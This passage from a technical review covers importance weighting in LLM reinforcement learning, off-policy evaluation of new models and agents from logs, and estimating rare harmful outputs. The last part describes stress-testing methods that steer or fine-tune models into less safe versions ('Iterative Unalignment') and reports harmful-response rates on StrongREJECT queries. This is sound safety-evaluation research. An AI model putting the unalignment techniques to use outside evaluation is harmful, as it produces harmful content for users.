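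The main experiment trained the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths using samplers at three levels of precision. With 8-bit numbers, even uncorrected training was stable for 800 updates and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the sampler stored its memory of earlier tokens in 4-bit floating-point numbers, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 updates, while score centering reached 52% and truncation 51%. At the lowest precision, score centering reached 30%, truncation 12% and every other method less than 5%.

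With stale samples, however, score centering worked best when combined with truncated or masked importance weights. In this experiment, a smaller model's sampler received new parameters only every 64 updates. Score centering removes the drift, but it still measures which tokens lead to reward on the old model's text. Marek and Ryabinin therefore recommend keeping an importance weight whenever the trainer can move far from the sampler.

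In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate the ratio's two functions in PPO and GRPO, weighting each token and determining which tokens to drop. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles with two updates per batch. Setting the weight to 1 while keeping the clipping made little difference, but removing the clipping made training unstable. DAPO and GSPO also worked without the weight. In a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, neither change did much harm. The final reward was 0.74 for the full method, 0.71 without the weight and 0.73 without clipping.

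PPO's clipping has no effect when the trainer makes only one update per batch, because the trainer's old and new probabilities are identical when it computes the update, so every ratio is 1. GRPO collapsed in this setting during an 800-step run. The paper attributes the collapse to the missing limit on updates, but a separate engine still generated the text, so the drift that Marek and Ryabinin describe could also have contributed.

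The proposed replacement, LGPO, doesn't need the old probabilities. It skips every response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above 0.86 under the current model. It does this because changing a probability p by a small amount d produces a KL divergence of at least d²/(2p(1 − p)), which is about 25 times as large at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch. Skipping responses at random at the same rate led to collapse within 100 steps, so it matters which responses are skipped.

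LGPO averaged 26.0% on maths benchmarks with one model and 34.0% with another, compared with 25.5% and 33.0% for GRPO. It also cut the time for one pass through the data from 3.37 to 2.85 hours. With 16 updates per batch on the puzzles, its final reward was 0.76, compared with 0.66 for GRPO. The models had at most 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues expect LGPO to get worse if developers reuse data much more heavily.

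The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. After a handful of updates, most ratios are close to 1, so leaving them out changes little, and most of the benefit comes from limiting the updates. A low-precision sampler errs in a consistent direction, so cancelling the drift matters more. When the data is stale, the new model would write different text, and the weights become useful. In household tasks set in a text game, Hu and colleagues removed both the per-token weights and the rejection of drifted responses. Success on familiar tasks after 40 updates was 35.0%, compared with 81.0% when both were in place. Because they removed both together, the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

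Reducing the mismatch at its source also helps. Li and colleagues recorded which subnetworks the model used for each token and reused them in later updates, which raised a GRPO variant's score from 33.98% to 36.80%.

### When failure shows

Some failures are obvious in the training metrics. Ye and colleagues trained one model for 1,840 steps with the plain ratio of trainer to sampler probabilities, and the range containing the middle 96% of token ratios eventually exploded. In their GRPO run, the gradient and the KL divergence spiked late in training as the reward collapsed. When Hu and colleagues masked individual tokens, the reward fell from 0.18 to 0.01 and the entropy of the model's predictions rose from 0.37 to 5.6.

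The average token ratio, like any average weight, should be 1. If it drifts from 1, the logged probabilities are probably wrong or a few very large ratios dominate the batch. The models may still differ greatly over a whole response even when the average stays at 1.

A short test may end before training collapses. Marek and Ryabinin added fixed random errors to a sampler's parameters. Training with truncated importance sampling was stable with the smallest errors, but collapsed after about 180 steps with larger ones and after about 40 with the largest. They suggest that mild mismatch does the same damage more slowly. This could explain why one team found 8-bit generation stable with per-token weights while another saw runs diverge with 16-bit generation.

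Other failures don't cause a crash. In a long experiment by Hu and colleagues, a model trained without rejecting drifted responses scored 30.6% on competition problems at around update 5,000 and again at around 5,900. With rejection, the score rose from 32.2% to 33.7%. At the end, the measured drift was only about 5% higher in the run without rejection. Without the other run for comparison, a developer would probably have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

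Their drift measure can also miss large changes, because it compares only the probability of the token that the sampler chose. Suppose the old model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and the new one gives 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39. Whenever the sampler picks the first token, the measured drift is zero, although the KL divergence is 1.39. If the third token starts a harmful action, the measure would miss the change in 60% of samples.

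When the trainer computes both probabilities in the ratio, the ratio may not reveal the engine mismatch. With one update per batch, every ratio is 1 and the clipped share is zero, however much the sampler's probabilities differ from the trainer's. To detect the mismatch, the developer needs the earlier test, which compares logged probabilities with recomputed ones.

A model's behaviour can also change with little effect on the reward. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a loss that gave long responses more weight raised the share of responses cut off at the length limit from 18.8% to 45.3% within about 150 updates, while the average reward fell only from 0.430 to 0.403. The loss caused this, not the ratio, but drift towards the sampler could be just as hard to see. Such drift acts on every token, including those that don't affect the reward, so it could gradually change how often a model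 refuses a request or asks for permission. A developer who cares about such behaviour needs to measure it directly on fresh responses throughout training.

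## Evaluating a new model from an old model's logs

Before releasing a new model, a developer can use off-policy evaluation to estimate its average outcome from the old model's logs, which record what users asked, how the model responded and how things turned out. The prompts stay the same while the model's behaviour changes, so a logged response a to a prompt x has a weight of π(a|x)/π₀(a|x), where π is the new model and π₀ the old one.

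### Estimators for a single decision

Suppose an assistant receives borderline medical questions and either answers or refuses. The old model answered 10% of them, and the new one answers 50%. Users find 80% of answers and 20% of refusals helpful, so the true helpfulness rate is 0.26 for the old model and 0.50 for the new one. A typical log of 1,000 questions from the old model has 100 answers with a weight of 5 each and 900 refusals with a weight of 0.556 each.

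Researchers in this field call the plain weighted average inverse propensity scoring (IPS). The propensity is the probability that the old policy gave to the logged action, and it is the denominator of the weight. If r is the outcome,

V_IPS = (1/n) Σ w_i r_i.

Here that is (5 × 80 + 0.556 × 180)/1,000 = 0.50. The self-normalised form (SNIPS) divides by Σ w_i instead of n.

The direct method uses no weights. The developer fits an outcome model q(x, a), which predicts the outcome of action a for prompt x, and averages its predictions over what the new model would do:

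V_direct = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a|x_i) q(x_i, a).

The old model's choices determine where q has data, so q may be least accurate for the actions the new model prefers. Seaman and Vansteelandt (2018) warn in *Introduction to Double Robust Methods for Incomplete Data* that this kind of extrapolation is hard to diagnose and can cause large bias.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weights to correct its errors on the logged actions:

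V_DR = V_direct + (1/n) Σ w_i (r_i − q(x_i, a_i)).

The doubly robust estimator comes from 1970s survey statistics, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied it to policies. It is right on average if either the propensities or the outcome model is right. The table shows the expected estimates for the medical questions under various mistakes. In every case, the predicted helpfulness of refusals is correct.

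| Assumed share answered by old model | Predicted helpfulness of answers | IPS | SNIPS | Direct | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 0.8 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 2.09 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The doubly robust estimator can also be more precise. When everything is correct, its standard error is 0.021, compared with 0.042 for IPS and 0.026 for SNIPS. Dudík and colleagues found a similar advantage on nine public datasets where they knew the propensities exactly. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimator had lower variance. The direct method was badly biased because its linear outcome model was too simple.

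The last two rows of the table follow from a formula that Dudík and colleagues proved. Let Δ be the outcome model's error for an action, and let δ = 1 − p/p̂, where p is the true propensity and p̂ the assumed one. The corrected estimate's bias is the average of Δ · δ over the new model's choices, while the direct method's bias is the average of Δ alone. Overestimating a propensity keeps δ between 0 and 1, so the correction removes part of the error. Underestimating it by more than half puts δ below −1, so the correction increases the error. In the last row δ is −4, so an error of −0.1 in the direct estimate becomes +0.4. The average weight in that row is 2.96 instead of 1, so a developer who checks it before normalising will notice the problem.

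### When both models are slightly wrong

In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2007) tested the estimators on a simulated population with half of the outcomes missing. The true average outcome was 210, but the observed outcomes averaged 200. The analyst saw four background variables only in distorted form, so the outcome regression and the logistic propensity model were both somewhat wrong.

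Neither model looked wrong in a sample of 200. The regression explained 81% of the variance, its residuals showed little sign of a pattern, and a standard test of the logistic model detected no problem. The table shows the errors over 1,000 simulated samples of each size.

| Method | Root mean squared error, n = 200 | Root mean squared error, n = 1,000 | Median error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
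| Regression (direct method) | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 8.4 | 12.1 | 2.8 |
| Doubly robust | 13.0 | 157.2 | 5.3 |

More data made both weighted methods worse. A few people had estimated propensities close to zero, and a larger sample is more likely to include one of them. The doubly robust estimator was the worst of the three even by median error, which is little affected by the most extreme samples.

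In their reply, *Comment*, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) reran the simulation and found one sample in which a single person had a true weight of 38.7 and an estimated weight of 17,068. The doubly robust estimate for that sample was −2,213. They also showed that the success of regression was partly luck. When they reversed which outcomes were missing and changed nothing else, regression had an error of 5.2, compared with 3.0 to 3.4 for various doubly robust estimators. They argue that no estimator is reliable when the weights vary this much, and that the data usually can't show which one suits the situation. They advise either giving no estimate or trying several versions of both models and reporting how much the answer changes.

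This is a serious warning for language models, whose computed propensities for long responses can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Several decisions in a row

Let ρ₁, ρ₂, … be the ratios for the successive turns of a session. Later actions can't affect an earlier outcome, so the per-decision estimator is

(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t (ρ₁ · … · ρ_t) r_t,

which uses the same prefix product as some training methods. If every turn were a medical question like the ones above, the weight's second moment would be 2.8 for the first turn's outcome and about 27,000 for the tenth's. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that even the self-normalised version often has too much variance to be useful. It also offers no advantage for agents whose only outcome is whether the task succeeded in the end.

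*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) extends double robustness to sequences of decisions. Its estimator is unbiased and can have much lower variance than importance weighting alone, but the paper also proves that some sequential evaluation problems are hard for any method.

Stationary-distribution ratios avoid the long product. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, describe an estimator that gives each logged step the weight

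(d_π(s)/d_π₀(s)) · (π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)).

This weight is a product of two ratios, however long the session is. The developer has to estimate the first ratio, and errors in that estimate can cause a large bias. Tang and colleagues therefore add an estimate of future reward from each state. The remaining bias is an average of the product of the errors in the two estimates, as in the single-decision case. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) shows that using such ratios alone also wastes some of the information in the data.

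This method helps little with language models unless the developer makes further assumptions. A model's next output can depend on the entire conversation, so the state is all the text so far, and its ratio is again the product of all the earlier ratios. For the method to help, the developer has to summarise the conversation in a few recurring states, such as "first question" or "complaint", and hope that the summary omits nothing important.

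| Estimator | What has to be right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | Propensities, coverage | Variance |
| SNIPS | Propensities, coverage | Variance, hides missing coverage |
| Per-decision | Propensities at every turn, coverage | Variance for late outcomes |
| Direct | Outcome model for the new model's actions | Bias from extrapolation |
| Doubly robust | Propensities and coverage, or the outcome model | Large errors if both are wrong |
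| Stationary ratios | State ratios, propensities, choice of states | Bias from the estimated ratio |

### Causal Judge Evaluation

The most detailed test of these estimators on language models comes from Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five policies:

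- the old model, Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt;
- a clone, which was the same model and prompt with a different random seed;
- the same model with a modified system prompt;
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B;
- a policy that gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful responses.

GPT-5 scored every response, and Landesberg and Narayan treated its scores as the truth. They used GPT-4.1 nano, which cost about a sixteenth as much, as the everyday judge. They compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes, gave them GPT-5's scores for between 5% and 100% of the prompts, and repeated each combination 50 times. The table shows the share of policy pairs that selected methods ranked correctly. Guessing would score 50%. Average errors exclude the unhelpful policy.

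| Method | Responses used | Pairs in right order | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | Old | 38% | 0.160 |
| IPS, stabilised weights | Old | 47% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, unstabilised weights | Old and fresh | 78% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | Old and fresh | 94% | 0.026 |
| Judge's scores, uncalibrated | Fresh | 91% | 0.083 |
| Judge's scores, calibrated | Fresh | 94% | 0.026 |

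Calibration here means learning a function f that converts the cheap judge's score S into the expected GPT-5 score Y. The function can only rise or stay level as the judge's score rises. The best version first adjusts for the length of the response, since judges tend to favour long ones. To remove the remaining bias, the method adds the average error on the n_L labelled responses:

(1/n) Σ f(S_i) + (1/n_L) Σ (Y_i − f(S_i)),

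where the f in the second sum comes from a fit that left out the response in question. This is a doubly robust estimator in which the missing data are labels.

Fresh responses mattered far more than calibration for ranking the policies, since even the uncalibrated judge ranked 91% of the pairs correctly. Calibration mattered for the scores themselves, because the uncalibrated judge's 95% intervals never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. With calibration and a bootstrap that refits the calibration function each time, about 95% of the intervals contained it.

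The calibration function can also fail for a new policy. Landesberg and Narayan test this by checking whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero on that policy's responses. They recommend using 50 to 200 labels for the test. Three of the new policies passed. The unhelpful one failed by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the judge greatly overrated its responses.

### Why a high effective sample size did not help

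Landesberg and Narayan expected stabilised weights to fix the log-based estimates. Their method replaces each weight with a rising or falling function of the judge's score, combines these candidate weights to minimise variance, and rescales the result to average 1. This raised the effective sample size (ESS) from under 1% of the data to over 80% for the three policies that really differed from the old model, but the ranking was still no better than chance.

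Weights that are nearly equal can't move an estimate far from the plain average. If the weights average 1, the weighted and plain averages differ by at most

(standard deviation of the scores) × √(n/ESS − 1).

With an ESS of 95%, that is 0.23 standard deviations, and with 85% it is 0.42. Every policy therefore gets roughly the old model's average score, including the one designed to be unhelpful. This probably also explains the small average error in the table, which leaves that policy out. The width of the intervals was a warning, since they contained the true value 99% of the time, but a developer who looked only at the ESS and the average error would have missed it.

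Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error. Choose any region of prompts and responses, and let α be the share of the new model's probability in that region and β the share of the old model's. Then

standard error ≥ σ · (α/√(βn)) · √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any prompt and response in the region, and χ² measures how much the two models differ within it. About βn logged responses fall in the region, so an average over them has a standard error of at least σ/√(βn), and this average makes up a share α of the final estimate. For the hazardous requests in the pilot, α is 0.2, β is 0.01, σ is 0.5 and χ² is zero. With 1,000 requests the bound is 0.032, while the actual standard error was 0.045.

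For language models they choose the region with a measure called target-typicality coverage (TTC):

1. Score the new model's own responses by their average surprisal per token, which is the average of −log π.
2. Find the value that 90% of these responses stay below, so that α = 0.9.
3. Count the share of the old model's responses that also stay below it. This share is the TTC, an estimate of β.

The next table gives their diagnostics. Its last column adds the coverage penalty α/√β, calculated from the TTC.

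| New policy | ESS, raw | ESS, stabilised | TTC | Reported inflation of standard error | α/√β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26% | 99% | 80% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 85% | 26% | 37.6 | 1.8 |

They advise against relying on logs if the TTC is below 70%, a threshold they set for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 prompts. The TTC separated the clone from the other policies. But low coverage alone at most doubles the standard error, so most of the reported inflation must come from the χ² term, which reflects uneven weights within the region. The modified prompt had the best coverage of the three and the worst inflation, so a high TTC is weak evidence that weighting will work.

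It is also weak evidence of safety. The region leaves out a tenth of the new model's responses, and a rare new behaviour could fall entirely within that tenth. The TTC would still look good, as the ESS did for the pilot without hazardous requests.

The clone's result is the most worrying. The clone was the same model with the same prompt, so every weight should have been 1, the ESS 100% and the TTC 90%. The raw ESS was 26% because the computed probabilities were wrong. Landesberg and Narayan computed them by teacher forcing, which means feeding a saved response back into a model and reading off the probability of each token. They suspect the errors came from differences in tokenisation, rounding and the hosting service's software. If the errors in the log-weights were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.2 for a whole response would be enough to cut the ESS to 26%. They found only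 one hosting service with reliable teacher forcing for open models, and the main closed providers didn't offer it for chat models.

These errors and the real differences between the policies both damaged the log-based estimates, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also covers only one benchmark of single responses and five policies, or ten pairs. One policy was deliberately bad and another was a copy. The "truth" came from a model whose scores varied from run to run, and the judge came from the same company, so the two may share biases that human raters would not. The gap between 47% and 94% is still too large for these limitations alone to explain.

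### Agents and replayed logs

An agent's actions change what it sees next, so a log from one model soon stops matching what would have happened with another. This matters for routers, which send each step of a task to the cheapest adequate model. Developers often test a router by replaying a log, inserting another model's recorded output at one step and assuming that the rest of the log would have been the same. This amounts to giving every logged step a weight of 1.

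*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how wrong this is on software-repair tasks, using two Qwen3 models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. The experiment stopped each run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the environment in a fresh container, and let either the same model or the other one continue. The same-model runs show how much of the change comes from random variation. The table gives the results for the switches at 30%.

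| | Small to large model | Large to small model |
|---|---|---|
| Next action differs after a switch | 74% | 77% |
| Next action differs with the same model | 35% | 6% |
| Remaining log still valid after a switch | 3% | 8% |
| Remaining log still valid with the same model | 27% | 74% |

After late switches, 34% and 39% of the remaining log was still valid. Gonuguntla also used each model's recorded runs to predict whether a switched run would solve the task. The predictions were correct 97 to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. Replay missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two that didn't happen, so always predicting failure would have made two fewer errors.

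With only five cases and agents that solved at most 3% of tasks, the experiment doesn't show that replay would misrank good routers. The evidence that actions diverge is much stronger, because it comes from about 900 runs. Importance weights are the standard correction, but Gonuguntla expects them to fail here. Multiplying the ratios over 50 steps would leave almost no effective sample, and the old model gives nearly zero probability to most commands the new one would write.

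Another option is a learned world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action, so that a new agent can act in a simulation. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, trained such models on logs from four tasks, including online shopping and text-based household chores. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the world model generates a compact representation of the next observation. The agent's probabilities also steer that prediction towards situations that fit its behaviour.

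The researchers created policies of varying quality by replacing 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They ran every version in the real environment to get the true ranking, then compared it with the estimated one. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| World model | +0.82 |
| Self-normalised weighting | +0.48 |
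| Fitted estimate of future reward | +0.10 |
| Direct method | −0.07 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Plain weighting | −0.61 |

Importance weighting was unlikely to work well because the log-ratios for whole runs reached 35 nats, a factor of about 10¹⁵. Self-normalised weighting still matched or beat the world model in three of the six settings. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent.

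The test was also fairly easy. A rule that ranked policies by how rarely they acted at random would probably have done well without any data. Five of the six settings compared only five policies, and one 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. The results concern ranking, so they don't show whether a world model can estimate a success rate. A world model also has no data on actions that never appear in the logs, so if the old agent never deleted a file, the simulated result of a deletion is a guess. Liu and colleagues suggest using the world model to shortlist agents and then running the closest contenders in the real environment.

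### A case with few choices

Weighting is more practical when the policies differ only in a small decision. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) studies a health coach that chose a tool option (web search, running code, sending an email or no tool) and a concise or detailed style at each turn, which makes eight combinations. The same language model wrote the text under every policy, so the probability of the text given those choices cancels from the ratio. If the old policy gives each combination a probability of at least 5%, the weight for a single turn can't exceed 20.

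The coach's logs did not include its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with one classifier for the tool and another for the style, and multiplied the two ratios. They capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of turns.

Users rated only 280 of the 350 turns. If satisfied users rate more often, an average of the ratings is too high. A further model therefore estimates the probability p_t that the user rates turn t, and the doubly robust estimate becomes

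(1/T) Σ_t [q(x_t, π) + (m_t/p_t) · w_t · (r_t − q(x_t, a_t))],

where T is the number of turns, q(x_t, π) is the predicted rating under the new policy, and m_t is 1 if the user left a rating and 0 otherwise. A rated turn with a policy weight of 2 and a 40% chance of a rating gets a total weight of 5. The correction works only if the recorded features explain who leaves a rating. If annoyed users close the page without rating, and nothing else in the log distinguishes them, the estimate stays too high and its diagnostics look normal.

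The policy of always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.30, against 0.04 for never using one. But it hurt users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, whose satisfaction fell by 1.4 standard deviations. The combined score also depends heavily on how its parts are weighted. Always using a tool did slightly worse on both the unweighted objective measure and overall satisfaction.

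With seven users in four groups, each group result rests on a few people at most, so the numbers illustrate the method but are only weak evidence about health coaching. The estimates also treat each turn separately, so they omit any effect of a tool call on the rest of the conversation, such as the user losing patience while waiting.

### Choosing between logs and fresh outputs

The choice depends mainly on whether the developer can safely run the new model and observe the outcome that matters.

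1. If the new model can respond to the logged prompts and a judge can score the responses, the developer should generate fresh ones. They should have trusted raters label a random sample of 50 to 200 per model to check the judge, and more if they need precise scores. In the medical example, about 140 fresh responses with user ratings are as informative as 1,000 logged ones under IPS.
2. If only real users can supply the outcome, and the new policy changes a few recorded choices, weighting the logs is reasonable. The developer needs the true propensities, a minimum probability for every choice, an average weight close to 1, and enough cases of the outcome in each important group. It also requires logs that nobody has manipulated.
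3. A doubly robust combination is worthwhile if the weights pass those checks and the outcome model predicts well on held-out data. If it differs greatly from the direct estimate, a few extreme weights may be responsible. The developer should then report both estimates and collect fresh data. For long responses from clearly different models, adding the logs to fresh outputs has shown no benefit.
4. Agents should run in a sandbox, a copy of the environment where mistakes do no damage. If that is too expensive for every candidate, a world model can help choose which ones to run.
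5. If the new model can't run safely anywhere and its choices are not in the logs, the logs can give only a range. A small, closely watched release to a random group of users will then say more than any reweighting, provided that the worst outcome in the range is tolerable.

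## Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs

If a model responds harmfully to a certain request once in 10,000 times, a test of 500 responses has a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones. Yet if the model receives that request a million times a day, it will give about 100 harmful responses daily. Estimating the rate to within about 10% by ordinary sampling would take around a million responses.

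Unlike a developer working from old logs, an evaluator looking for a rare harm can choose the sampling distribution Q, as the shield physicists did. The evaluator can then use a Q that makes the harm common in the sample. Researchers call such a Q a proposal.

### The ideal proposal

Let h(y) be 1 if response y is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let μ be the probability of harm under the original model P. The estimator averages w(y)h(y) over responses from Q. Its variance is smallest when the second moment is smallest, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

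E_Q[w²h] = Σ P(y)² h(y)/Q(y) ≥ (Σ P(y) h(y))² = μ².

The two sides are equal when Q(y) = P(y)h(y)/μ. This ideal proposal samples only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model. Every sampled response has weight μ, so a single sample gives μ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, but practical proposals can aim to approximate it.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the cost of falling short. If a share r of the proposal's responses is harmful, the variance of an estimate from n responses, divided by μ², is

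(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² compares the harmful responses of P with those of Q. Ordinary sampling has a χ² of zero but a tiny r. With 500 responses and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, its standard error is 4.5 times the rate itself. A proposal with r = 0.5 and χ² = 1 cuts that to 8% of the rate.

### A less safe version of the model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a less safe version of the tested model as the proposal. They adjust the model's internal activations so that it complies with harmful requests more often, then weight its responses to correct for the difference from the original model. Three settings control how far the two differ: the strength of the adjustment, the share α of the original's probabilities mixed in at each token, and the point in the response where the original model takes over.

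Mixing ensures that the proposal can produce every response the original model can, because it gives each token at least α times its original probability. Mixing token by token caps each token's ratio at 1/α, so with α = 0.5 a 20-token response could still have a weight of about a million. Mixing whole responses would cap the weight of the entire response at 1/α, which is 2 in this example.

Angell and colleagues choose the settings by the cross-entropy method, which looks for the proposal with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal one. They generate trial responses under randomly chosen settings and then minimise

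−(1/n) Σ w(y_i) h(y_i) log Q(y_i).

This favours proposals that often produce the harmful responses most likely under the original model. The researchers tuned the settings on a tenth of the queries and used the same proposal for every query.

The main test used five open models and 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. For most queries, 1,000 weighted responses gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Across their experiments, Angell and colleagues report matching ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

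The 10,000 ordinary responses also changed how safe the models looked. The table shows the share of queries with at least one response that the judge model classified as harmful.

| Model | Single most likely response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

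### How far the evidence goes

The comparison with ordinary sampling gives little information about the rarest harms. Angell and colleagues left out every query for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no harm, leaving only about 56 queries for Olmo 3. When just one of the 10,000 responses is harmful, the reference rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is included only if at least one of its 10,000 responses is harmful, so its reference rate is at least ten times too high.

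Some of the estimates are far too small for the test to check. For Phi-4 and a query about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 in a trillion. A harmless-looking rewording raised it to 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate as small as the first shows that the original model would almost never write the particular harmful responses sampled from the proposal, but the model might write other harmful responses.

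Ordinary sampling confirmed that a query's wording affects the risk of a harmful response. For each of 100 queries, Angell and colleagues took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and sampled 100 responses to it from Llama 3.1 8B. The model produced at least one harmful response for 61% of these rewordings, compared with 11% of the original queries.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for the method and proposes an alternative that samples only from the original model. At intervals, the alternative sorts the unfinished responses into groups, copies those in rare groups and drops some in common ones, keeping each group's total weight the same. Its estimates are unbiased however the groups are formed. The table shows average estimates for Llama 3.1 8B from five runs of 1,024 responses.

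| Kind of harm | 10,000 ordinary responses | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

These harms are too common to test the method well. Ordinary sampling with the same number of responses would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28% of the true rates, errors no larger than the weighted ensemble's. The rebuilt proposal also seems to have been a poor one, since it produced harmful responses less often than the original model in the first two categories.

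### A harm that the proposal does not find

Suppose a model can do harm in two ways when someone asks about a medicine. It explains how to misuse the medicine with probability 10⁻⁵ and states a dangerously wrong dose with probability 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the total probability of harm is 10⁻⁴. The evaluator builds a proposal that refuses less often. The proposal explains misuse in half of its responses, but it states a dangerously wrong dose with probability 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, half as often as the original model.

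A misuse response has a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 0.00002, and a wrong dose has a weight of 2. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 96% chance of containing no wrong dose.

| | No wrong dose (96% of samples) | One wrong dose (4%) |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Estimate | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| Reported standard error | 0.0000003 | 0.002 |
| ESS of the harmful responses | 500 out of 500 | 1 out of 501 |
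| Average weight of all responses | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The estimator is unbiased, but its estimate is usually ten times too low and occasionally twenty times too high. Its true standard error is 0.0004, about 1,300 times the standard error usually reported. Ordinary sampling would have had a standard error of 0.0003, so the proposal distribution made the estimate worse while making it look extremely precise. The average weight does not reveal the problem, because the missing harmful outputs change it by only 0.00009.

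Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, Iterative Unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. A KL penalty, with its strength set by the ESS, keeps the copy close to the original. They warn that the observed ESS can stay high no matter how badly the proposal covers unseen forms of the event. The training signal therefore has to include every important form, though including some harmless responses as well only wastes samples.

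Their experiments show that the method has a smaller advantage over ordinary sampling when an event can take several forms. They estimated the probability that GPT-2 Small writes three given words within ten tokens, and counted the samples needed to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value. Not counting training, their method needed 2,090 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling when the words had to appear in a fixed order, and 196 times fewer when any order would do. The second event is three times as common, which explains part of the difference. The rest is probably because six possible orders are harder to cover than one.

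Liu and colleagues found a problem similar to the medicine example when they tuned proposals to toxic stories above a strict threshold and then lowered the threshold without drawing new samples. Angell and colleagues' method was within about 3% of the reference value at the original threshold, but at the lowest threshold it gave 0.00012 instead of 0.00029, which is 58% too low. The weighted ensemble was within 2% when it grouped unfinished stories by the model's internal representations before switching to the toxicity score. An evaluator who widens the definition of harm should therefore build a new proposal.

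Even a benchmark with known answers can hide this failure if it scores methods by squared relative error. A method that always returns zero has an error of exactly 1. Ordinary sampling with 1,000 samples has an expected error of 10 million on an event with probability 10⁻¹⁰, because a single occurrence among the samples produces an enormous overestimate. Yang and colleagues saw the largest apparent improvement on an event whose estimates were consistently too low. They prefer to count how many powers of ten separate the estimate from the truth, and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

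### Checks that can reveal a missing harm

The most useful check is a second proposal designed to find harm in a different way. One that produces wrong doses half the time gives an estimate of about 0.00009, nine times the first. Pooling 500 responses from each proposal, with the mixture probability as the denominator of the weights, gives 0.0001 with a standard error of 0.000005. Two proposals that differ only in how much they reduce refusals would give similar estimates even if both missed the same kind of harm. Sorting the harmful responses by kind also helps, because it shows which known kinds are absent.

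Ordinary samples provide an independent check when the evaluator can draw enough of them. Among 50,000 ordinary responses, the expected number of harmful ones is 0.5 under the first estimate and 5 at the true rate. Three or more would appear 88% of the time at the true rate, but only 1.4% of the time if the estimate were right. For probabilities near 10⁻⁹, this check requires far too many samples, but the evaluator can at least test the same procedure on a related, more common harm.

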